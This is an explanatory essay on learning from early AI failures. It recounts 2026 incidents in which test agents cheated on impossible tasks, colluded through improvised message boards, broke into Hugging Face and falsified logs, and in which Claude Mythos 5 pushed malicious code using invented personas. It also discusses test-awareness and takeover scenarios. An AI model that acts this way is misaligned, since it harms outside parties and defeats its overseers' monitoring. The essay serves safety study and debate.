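How much a passed safety test shows depends on how hard alignment is, which people disagree about. If training usually works, a pass is good evidence that the model is safe, but if training nearly always fails, a pass is almost worthless because most models that pass are unsafe ones the tests missed. Using several independent tests helps a great deal. The essay suggests that developers with a full set of excellent tests might be able to repeat training and testing safely thousands of times, while with only two or three tests, even a handful of rounds could go wrong.

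The plan covers only systems about as capable as human experts. A much more capable AI might get around the tests in ways no person would think of. The essay's hope is that by the time such an AI exists, earlier systems will be able to do much of the safety research. Its optimism also rested on the record up to 2025, when Anthropic could still write, "We have not yet failed badly at alignment."

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

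OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into pieces of software. In July 2026 it gave these tests to tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, working in separate, sealed-off computing environments. Some of the tests turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research. The agents mainly wanted to find out how the test they were taking was scored so that they could fool the scoring system, which they believed would check whether they had solved each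 problem in the intended way. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who later handled the problem did not learn how serious this was. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a shared system and shut it down. Security staff closed one known hole, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. BOAC made a similar mistake in 1954, when it put the Comet back into service after engineers had fixed other possible faults but not the one that had caused the crashes.

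Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intruders earlier that week. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, by which time agents had also broken into OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI connected this to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and announced the connection on 21 July.

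The damage was limited. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and several passwords and access keys. Some agents copied private test data to a public page. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models and software its users download, and OpenAI said its customers' data and services were unaffected.

Hugging Face's recovery supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen keys. Its experience also shows a drawback of restrictions. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safety filters blocked their requests because they could not distinguish the staff from attackers. The staff used a freely downloadable model instead and finished in hours what would normally take days. But no person had directed the AI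 that attacked Hugging Face, so a policy aimed only at malicious users would not have covered the attack.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the internal model that was mainly responsible. It also paused part of the training of the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Swoboda and colleagues had doubted that AI companies would pause even when the stakes were high. OpenAI did pause, at considerable cost, but only after its own systems had failed.

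OpenAI also now requires that other software monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI has refined its monitoring since July with the benefit of hindsight, so this incident is easier to catch than an unfamiliar one would be. OpenAI already had such monitoring in July, and it would probably have worked, but the company had not applied it to these tests. Similarly, the FAA had enough information in 2018 to ground the 737 MAX but did not.

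OpenAI let outsiders investigate, which few technology companies would have done, but gave them much narrower access than air accident investigators have. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and looked mostly at the events of 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), summarising their report, explains that their remit excluded the earlier message boards, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and whether the company's remedies would work. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their wording. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation* posted on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air accident investigators have,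 by law if necessary.

The evidence was also less dependable than aircraft wreckage. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and they had succeeded at least once in about 7 per cent of the records examined, though only in small trials. The records were also so long and numerous that the investigators had to rely on other AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read much of them.

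### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The second incident happened a couple of weeks later, in tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 test runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters and connected the models to the internet to find out the most they could do.

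In 10 of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

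The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the tests within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the only protection was an alert person.

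AISI thinks the difficulty of the task was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led Mythos 5 to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the test. But it also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to AISI (2026), telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less common. Ignorance therefore does not seem to fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues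 found similar but less pronounced behaviour in models from other companies.

AISI now requires its staff to justify giving a model internet access. It is also tightening control of network traffic, adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checking that its tasks have a legitimate solution. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that open internet access was no longer AISI's standard practice. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the model's conduct severe.

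Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when the company's Claude models got into other organisations' computers during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in July after searching about 141,000 records. It found the fourth only in August, while collecting records to share with METR, although the break-in dated from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Developers can learn from failures only if they notice them, and the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

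Governments have changed their rules more slowly than companies have. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in August that the disclosures had raised questions about liability and when companies must report such incidents. METR has asked AI companies to log these incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

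### Whether newer models behave better

Changes to monitoring and internet access make attacks harder, but it is less clear whether developers have made their models less inclined to attack. In AISI's replays of the July test, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their output also mentioned being tested more often. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

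An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose an older model attacks in 40 replays out of 100 and a newer one in 10. Better training could explain the whole drop. But the same drop could occur if the newer model suspects a test in 75 of the replays, never attacks in those, and attacks as often as the old model in the rest. It would then be just as dangerous as the old model whenever it thought nobody was testing it. *Putting up Bumpers* warned that repeated testing might select for models that can evade the tests.

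However, a model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave well. Mythos 5 often excused its attacks by reasoning that the targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing around it is real.

The results for OpenAI are worse. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model attacked outside targets more often than two of its predecessors. The attacks were simulated, and AISI had turned off the filters meant to block them. Astra was also probably far along in development by the time OpenAI understood what had happened in July, so the result may be weak evidence of what the company has learned since.

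### The dispute over warning shots

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, agreed in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but added that it "might be the last one we get".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt development of the most advanced AI, argue that people should not count on such warnings. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reason that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might call for building a better AI to defend against pandemics.

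They also expect people to get used to bad news. They recall that around 2010, some people thought the world would take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. When AIs did such things in laboratory tests, most people dismissed them because the attempts were rare and the circumstances artificial. A slightly more competent attempt the following year would hardly be news. Even a large shock might not help. Covid-19 did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause.

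Yudkowsky and Soares think warnings can be useful. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant pipe, and most later missions succeeded. They could do this because they understood almost every part of the spacecraft. AI developers, by contrast, retrain a misbehaving model until the problem becomes rare, without knowing exactly what was wrong inside it.

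The events of 2026 partly bear out Yudkowsky and Soares. OpenAI identified several likely causes, including impossible tasks, training that had rewarded cheating, and habits of cooperation that agents had carried over from tasks where it was allowed. That is a better diagnosis than Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted, but it concerns the model's training and behaviour, and nobody has found a specific fault inside the model. OpenAI also took the events seriously enough to pause training. Many of the remedies, however, are stronger barriers around the models. These are sensible, but relying on them alone would be dangerous if the underlying problem is that the models are willing to attack strangers to pass a test.

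In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne pose a puzzle about early failures, which they define as events that kill at least 10,000 people. If AI is certain to cause a failure at some point, and more powerful AI causes worse failures, then safety measures that postpone the first failure will also make it worse. They compare this to a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will make her fall worse because it will help her climb higher. They say AI safety researchers need to answer this puzzle.

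Most people would reply that safety measures also make a disaster less likely. Write *p* for the chance of a disaster and *d* for the number of people it would kill. Judged by the first disaster alone, a safety measure is worthwhile only if:

p × d with the measure < p × d without it

Suppose a disaster that kills 10,000 people is certain without a safety measure, but with the measure the first disaster would kill a million. To reduce expected deaths, the measure must cut the chance of disaster to below 1 in 100. If the later disaster would kill all eight billion people, it must cut the chance to below 1 in 800,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can improve this fast, because the measures depend on fallible people and institutions, and because preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one.

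Their argument gives some reason to question OpenAI's new barriers. Better-sealed computing environments might prevent another break-in like July's for a year or two, and the next agents to get out would then be much more capable. But the formula includes only the first disaster. An early disaster that killed 10,000 people would be preferable only if it made a later, larger one less likely, because if companies carried on as before, the world would suffer both.

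Early failures are worth having only if people learn from them, and Cappelen and colleagues are sceptical that they will. In their climbing analogy, they argue that if safety measures make one climb worse, the same reasoning applies to every later climb. But in answering another objection, they suppose that a town might learn from an attack on a nearby village and improve its defences. They also admit that they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a serious enough first disaster would persuade people to stop climbing altogether.

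## Spacecraft beyond repair and the claim that AI allows one attempt

Even when people learn from an early AI failure, the lesson may not apply to later, more dangerous systems. Engineers who send spacecraft to other planets face a smaller version of this problem. They can test a probe for years on Earth, but nobody can replace a broken part after launch.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses two lost Mars probes to argue that humanity will get only one attempt at building AI far more capable than people. In this debate, the "first critical try" means the first attempt where failure could not be corrected. NASA's records support most of what he writes about the probes, but cost-cutting contributed more to one of the losses than he suggests. Other spacecraft have worked the first time.

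### The update that cut off Viking 1

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a 90-day mission and was still sending back pictures and weather reports six years later. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) recounts that its batteries were wearing out by 1982 and that experts recommended draining them to a set voltage instead of for a set time. A tracking station in Australia sent the new instructions on 19 November 1982, and the lander never responded.

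Engineers soon realised that the battery instructions had overwritten the data that kept the lander's antenna pointed at Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to that antenna. Any command to repair the memory therefore had to arrive through an antenna that no longer pointed at Earth.

Ten months earlier, the engineers had prepared for a loss of contact by loading a program that would make the lander transmit by itself if it received nothing for about two months. But they had designed it in case the remaining receiver failed, and its transmissions used the same antenna. For four months they estimated where the antenna was pointing and sent commands at high power, 312 of them in one session. *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, announced a last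 plan to listen for an automatic signal on 5 May, but nobody received a signal from the lander again.

Yudkowsky writes that the antenna had been pointing at Viking's orbiter, but NASA had switched the orbiter off in 1980. He and NASA's mission page both date the fatal update to 11 November, while Mudgway's report dates it to 19 November. Neither detail affects Yudkowsky's point that the engineers had a way to correct mistakes from a distance and one mistake destroyed it. The Soviet Union lost its Mars probe Phobos 1 in a similar way in 1988. According to *Phobos 1 lost*, a typing error in a command shut down the system that kept the craft steady, so it could no longer point its antenna at Earth.

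The loss of Viking 1 is weaker evidence of how often careful engineers fail, because by 1982 the spacecraft had lasted about 25 times as long as planned and the small remaining staff was having commands typed in by hand.

### Mars Observer

Mars Observer disappeared on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The spacecraft had switched off its transmitter for a planned 14 minutes to protect it from the shock of small explosive charges that opened valves in the fuel system. The signal never returned, and investigators had no data from the time of the failure.

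NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) considered about 60 possible causes. In the most probable one, a little oxidiser, the chemical that makes the fuel burn, leaked through valves during the 11-month flight and condensed in cold pipes. When the craft pressurised its tanks, helium pushed the oxidiser into a fuel line, where it ignited on contact with the fuel and burst the pipe. The escaping gas set the craft spinning. Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* adds that the spin would have triggered a protective mode, interrupting the stored commands that were meant to turn the transmitter back on.

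In laboratory tests, enough oxidiser leaked through similar valves to make this explanation plausible, but most attempts to mix the chemicals in a copy of the pipes produced no surge in pressure. The board could not rule out three other causes. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* describes a separate review that came to broadly the same conclusions.

Yudkowsky places the explosion at the restart of the engine, but the craft went silent about 68 hours before the engine was due to fire. A more serious problem is that he presents Mars Observer as the work of extremely careful people who had tested the craft, learned from earlier missions and understood the physics, and who failed anyway. The board described a less careful project. NASA had planned a cheap, slightly modified Earth satellite, and kept to that approach after the design had changed substantially. The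 valves had worked well in Earth orbit, where they did not have to stay leak-proof for months in the cold. The board called this a "heritage trap". It also criticised inadequate testing, the removal of backup parts to save a few pounds, and the decision to switch off the transmitter at a critical moment.

Mars Observer is therefore evidence that people overestimate how far past success applies to a new situation. This is closer to Yudkowsky's worry about AI than the claim that the best engineering fails on new missions, for which Mars Observer is weak evidence.

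NASA could not recover the spacecraft, but it continued the Mars programme and flew several of the same instruments on later missions, starting with Mars Global Surveyor in 1996. According to Nautilus' *This Mars Probe Went Missing*, space agencies have learned valuable lessons from six decades of Mars missions.

### Apollo 11 and the Webb telescope

People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example and explains that people usually manage this by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to teach them what they need.

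NASA rehearsed almost every part of the Apollo 11 mission before July 1969. Apollo 8 had orbited the moon, Apollo 9 had tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 had flown it to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Only the final descent, the landing and the take-off from the moon were new. In a ground simulation shortly before the launch, a computer alarm led flight controllers to call off a landing that could safely have continued. They then wrote down the right response to every such alarm. When similar alarms sounded during the real descent, they knew within seconds that the crew could go on.

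Most critical systems had backups, but the lander had only one engine for leaving the moon. Engineers kept it as simple as they could. It needed no pumps, because gas pressure fed in the propellants, and no ignition system, because the propellants ignited on contact with each other. That same property probably led to the loss of Mars Observer. Until very late in the descent, the crew could also abandon the landing and return to orbit.

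Apollo cost about $26 billion, more than $250 billion in today's money, and employed around 400,000 people at its peak. Even so, Neil Armstrong put Apollo 11's chance of getting home safely at only 90 per cent, and its chance of landing on the Moon at about even. Three volunteers might accept a 10 per cent risk of death for themselves, but the same risk would be much harder to justify for everyone on Earth.

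The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, had to unfold itself on the way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, which are parts without a backup whose failure could ruin the mission. If each part works with probability *r* and they fail independently, the chance that all of them work is *r*³⁴⁴.

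| Chance that each part works | Chance that all 344 work |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 71% |
| 99.99% | 97% |

Parts that failed once in a thousand times would have been far too unreliable. Engineers practised unfolding the full-size sunshield on the ground, and it tore. They shook the spacecraft to imitate a launch, which loosened some of its fasteners. They also tested the telescope for about three months in a giant vacuum chamber that NASA had built for Apollo. They left room for correction where they could. Controllers on Earth could use motors to adjust each of the mirror's 18 segments, and could pause the unfolding if something looked wrong.

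Everything worked, but the telescope cost about $10 billion, roughly ten times the early estimates, and launched more than a decade late. NASA could delay it because nobody was racing to launch a rival. Its engineers could also reproduce cold, vacuum and vibration fairly well on the ground. But AI companies do compete, and it is much less clear what would count as a realistic test of a superintelligence.

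### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published in May 2026, Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier attempts. He writes that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the probes that came before it, but he claims that what people learn may not be enough.

Yudkowsky's main reason is that developers can safely experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. At some point they will have to rely on what they learned from those systems to control one that is strong enough to do so. That system will differ from the earlier ones in many ways, including that it may know it could win. He compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten, which a clever thief would return.

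Yudkowsky argues that a project can allow only one attempt even if many of its parts allow several. A shoe company can redesign a shoe repeatedly, but if it runs out of money, its founders usually can't start it again. France could have lost many skirmishes in 1940 without losing the war, but it couldn't go back and extend the Maginot Line. Yudkowsky is responding to the many people who say there will be plenty of AI systems and small failures to learn from.

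He applies the same reasoning to safeguards. Viking 1 was easier to repair because it could receive updates, but it was still on Mars, and an error in the updates brought the original problem back. Similarly, having several superintelligences keep one another in check might help, but if that plan fails, nobody can try another.

Yudkowsky thinks good engineers succeed on such projects largely by refusing hopeless ones. If someone asked an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that stops people ageing, the engineer would decline, because scientists don't have a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. Yudkowsky believes scientists understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside current AI models. He concludes that nobody should try to build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

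The spacecraft cases show only that projects with one attempt are hard, and that safeguards can fail along with whatever they protect. Whether AI is more like the moon landing or the virus depends on facts about AI.

### What weaker systems might teach

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, made the best-known reply in a 2022 post, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accused Yudkowsky of often blurring two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano thinks the second is false. He expects experiments and trial and error to provide a lot of feedback about what works, so researchers could make progress much as they do in other technologies.

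Whether Yudkowsky ever made the second claim is disputed. One commenter on *Irretrievability* reread his 2022 list of dangers, to which Christiano was replying. Yudkowsky had written that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he was extremely negative about how much this would help. The commenter judged Christiano's summary a mild exaggeration.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2022 that AIs may begin deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. The incidents of July 2026 fit this prediction fairly well, since people caught the models involved before they did much damage.

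In a new comment on the essay, Marks accepts that there will be critical tries. He writes that at each level of ability, AI has some probability of causing a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. But he thinks people can lower that probability substantially by studying how to align and control weaker systems, and by using those systems to strengthen the world's defences and do safety research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks expects only a limited number of these rounds of preparation, ending either in catastrophe or in AIs that can be trusted to manage the problem from then on.

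He complains that Yudkowsky seldom engages with the best reasons for expecting this preparation to work. *Irretrievability* did not change his mind, because it shows only that preparation can fall short. Another commenter cited the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who holds that nothing is truly unique and that people can usually learn something from similar cases. On that view, anyone who predicts that one step in AI development will be crucially different from all earlier steps needs to give a specific reason.

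### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith points out that a failure can be unrecoverable and still be very unlikely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water could die of poison and never learn from the mistake, but this is too unlikely to worry about. The argument that AI allows one attempt therefore needs separate evidence that failure is reasonably likely.

Carlsmith also suggests that the critical try would occur when AIs first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people would no longer be protected by AIs' inability to take over and would be safe only if AIs chose not to. He distinguishes four ways AIs could gain this advantage.

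An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. It might gain this advantage, for example, by improving and copying itself so fast that nobody could catch up. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world, including other AIs, strong enough to resist any single system.

Several AIs have a coordination advantage if they could take over by working together and are able to coordinate. Suppose a government uses one AI to run its weapons, another to guard its networks and a third to supervise both. The three together might be able to seize power, though none could do so alone. This situation is harder to avoid because people may need powerful AIs to restrain other powerful AIs. Carlsmith suggests limiting how much AIs can communicate with each other, at least while they are only somewhat more capable than people. Judging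 by the improvised message boards of July 2026, this will take constant effort.

AIs have a short-term correlation advantage when they have no joint plan, but humanity would lose control if enough of them grabbed power at around the same time. A war could give many of them an opportunity at once. One AI's open revolt could also prompt others to act, either to share in the gains or because they expected to be worse off if the revolt failed.

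A long-term correlation advantage is similar but spread over a longer period. One AI might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across data centres in one country, and six months later an unrelated AI might do the same in another. If people failed to contain such escapes, they could gradually lose control.

Only the long-term kind leaves much time for correction. If escapes came six months apart, people might contain the first AI, regain full control and prepare for the next, but a few days might not be enough. A unilateral or coordinated takeover leaves no such chance, because by definition the AIs would succeed if they tried. Yudkowsky's comparison with a lost spacecraft fits those two cases best. A long series of separate escapes would be more like early aviation accidents, if people noticed each one and fixed its cause.

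### Failing at an easy problem

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, uses the history of the steam engine to argue that a single attempt at alignment might not be enough even if the problem turns out to be easy. AI researchers sometimes rank how hard alignment might be by comparing it with other problems, and the steam engine stands for a fairly easy one. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has said he doesn't expect the company to fail if alignment is about that hard.

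Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot's vehicle had no proper brakes, which pumps had never needed, and by some accounts he crashed it into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine designing such a vehicle in 1765, with only pumps and similar machines to learn from, knowing that any serious mistake will be fatal. Inventors eventually solved every problem of the steam engine, but only because they could keep trying.

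Dickens describes two ways a company could fail at alignment even if it is easy. The company might align one model successfully, only for the same methods to fail on the next. A little tinkering could fix the problem, but the company won't get the chance if the new model is clever enough to hide the flaw and escape. Or the company might know what to do but skip some of it for fear of losing to a competitor. He puts the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10 per cent even if alignment is easy and the methods developed on weaker models also work on stronger ones.

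He admits that figure is a guess, and the example doesn't support only one side. People in 1765 knew a good deal about stopping heavy horse-drawn wagons, so a careful designer could have thought of brakes without crashing first. Alignment researchers can also draw on computer security and on long experience of supervising people who may be dishonest, but they would still have to recognise which lessons applied.

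### Survivors of an AI takeover

Some forecasters doubt that even a hostile AI would kill everyone. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people debated threats to humanity and estimated how likely they were. Some were experts on those threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The superforecasters' median estimate was a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts' was 3 per cent. One argument for low estimates was that killing everyone would be very hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down.

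Both groups thought a lesser disaster much more likely. The superforecasters gave a 2.13 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the AI experts gave 12 per cent. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for this lesser disaster suggests that extinction would follow in about one such disaster in six by the superforecasters' figures, or one in four by the experts'. This is only a rough guide, since a ratio of medians need not match what any individual believed. The forecasts are also four years old, and AI has progressed faster than both groups expected. The superforecasters' median prediction for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

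Survivors of an AI takeover might have no chance to recover. The Black Death left houses and workshops for survivors to use, but an AI that had taken over would still be there, and might keep the land, power stations and factories for its own use. It could also stop people from rebuilding anything that threatened it. The colonisation of the Americas is a closer precedent than the Black Death.

One commenter on *Irretrievability* observed that France could still resist after 1940, but that driving the Germans out was harder than keeping them out would have been. France also had powerful allies, whereas there would be no outside army to help if AIs controlled the whole world. Such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, even if millions of people survived.

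This answer depends on what the AI does afterwards. If it broke down, left the planet or took little interest in people, the survivors might eventually rebuild. Small groups in remote places therefore improve humanity's odds somewhat, though mainly in those cases.

### How well lessons carry over

Yudkowsky and his critics mostly agree that some AI failures would be impossible to correct and that people can learn something from weaker systems. They disagree about how well those lessons will apply to stronger systems.

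To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first AI able to take over differs in ten important ways from the last one its developers could safely test, and that any one difference might defeat their safety methods. If each difference independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the methods have a 90 per cent chance of holding. At 10 per cent each, that chance falls to 35 per cent, and at 30 per cent, to 3 per cent. Optimists expect few differences, or methods that can tolerate several, while pessimists expect many differences and think a single one may defeat the methods.

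Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats being a first try as a matter of degree in his comment on the essay. The first rocket to reach orbit was very different from anything before it, while a space capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly a first try, even with new astronauts on board. He places the first AI capable of taking over fairly near the rocket's end of the scale.

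Kokotajlo's most important reason is that an AI may be able to tell a test from real use. Engineers can test a capsule with a dummy of the right weight because the capsule behaves the same way with or without a living astronaut. Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine flight software with a hidden setting that changes how the craft behaves. The setting is on in every test and off in every real flight, and nobody can read the code. Even a long series of successful tests would then prove very little. Claude Mythos 5 often failed to tell real targets from simulated ones, but stronger models may do better.

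Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If people had to pass only one, and were no more overoptimistic than usual, he would give them about a two in three chance. The chance of passing two independent tries at those odds is four in nine. After accounting for AI companies' secrecy, their limited understanding of their own models and the pressure to race, he estimates an 80 or 90 per cent chance of failure on their current plans. These are personal judgements, and Marks would presumably give better odds.

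They agree that preparation can change the odds. Kokotajlo suggests running large, realistic tests that the AI cannot recognise as tests, so that the critical try is less of a *first* try. Developers could also make it less *critical* by adding layers of monitoring that would catch a misaligned AI before it could take over. He puts much of his hope in tools for reading what goes on inside a model. This work takes time, and in his team's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence until 2040 and keep AI development reversible until then.

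Researchers can check whether a safety method developed on one model works on its successor. If methods keep working through several large jumps in ability, that will support Marks and Christiano. The simulated attacks by OpenAI's newest model are a discouraging early sign. But even a long run of good results would come from models that could not yet take over, so it would not directly test Yudkowsky's argument about the first model that can.

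## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Whether plagues, wars and plane crashes can help predict how humanity will cope with AI depends on how well their lessons apply to AI and on how these cases were selected.

In the table, a trial is an occasion on which something went wrong, or nearly did, and people could learn from it.

| Case | Did harm come first? | What allowed recovery | Trials | Did prevention follow? | Has it lasted? |
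|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | Yes | Survivors, with land and buildings intact | Many outbreaks over centuries | Slowly | For smallpox; elsewhere it often lapsed |
| World wars | Yes | Undamaged regions, foreign aid | Two | Not after 1918; perhaps after 1945 | 81 years so far |
| Airliners | Yes | Each crash did limited damage | 645 fatal jet accidents | Yes | Mostly, with lapses such as the 737 MAX |
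| Nuclear weapons | Yes, in two cities | Undamaged areas nearby; untested for a large war | Two bombs, an unknown number of near misses | Yes, with some luck | 81 years so far |
| Ozone layer | Partly | Sunlight makes new ozone | One, with several treaty revisions | A little before the harm, mostly after | Yes, with a loophole |
| Ignition, asteroids, mirror bacteria | No | Not needed | None, apart from practice on a harmless asteroid | Ignition was impossible; for the others, partly | So far |
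| AI failures to 2026 | Yes | People caught them while the damage was small | A few known incidents | Partly | Too early to tell |
| Spacecraft | Yes | Agencies could build another, but not repair the lost one | One per spacecraft | Sometimes | Similar mistakes recurred |

Recovery always depended on something the harm had not reached. People became best at prevention where they had many small failures to study, as in aviation. They acted before any harm occurred only when scientists could explain the danger precisely and avoiding it required little sacrifice. Prevention lasted best when it needed little upkeep. Nobody has to fight smallpox outbreaks anymore, but quarantine stations, mask stockpiles and the supervision of aircraft makers all deteriorated once people stopped paying attention.

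These patterns come from famous cases, and dangers do not become famous at random.

### The Year 2000 bug

Plagues and wars leave obvious evidence, but a danger that someone stopped early may leave only a regulation or a repair bill. A list of catastrophes therefore includes only the times prevention failed, and anyone who uses it to judge how good people are at prevention will underestimate them.

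Successful prevention can also lead people to conclude that there was never any danger, because so little went wrong. This is known as the preparedness paradox. The historian Zachary Loeb, interviewed for WEKU's *Y2K* (2024), gave the example of the Year 2000 computer bug, and said that after a successful effort "people will then remember it as being a joke".

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so many computers would later read 2000 as 1900. Tests showed that this could do damage. Martyn Thomas recounts in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that when Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to the end of 1999, the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear operator ran the same test on a reactor's computers, which shut the reactor down.

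Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on the problem worldwide. When the date arrived, most of the failures were trivial. For example, a video shop in New York state billed a customer $91,250 for supposedly renting a film for 100 years. In one serious failure, software used in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

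The economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that fears about Y2K were exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), he concluded that most of the money was wasted and that, outside a few critical systems, people should have waited for faults and fixed them as they appeared. His best evidence came from the places that had prepared least. Italy's official coordinating body first met in February 1999, and English-speaking governments and advisers warned travellers about countries that seemed unready, but Italy had few problems. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing were also mostly fine.

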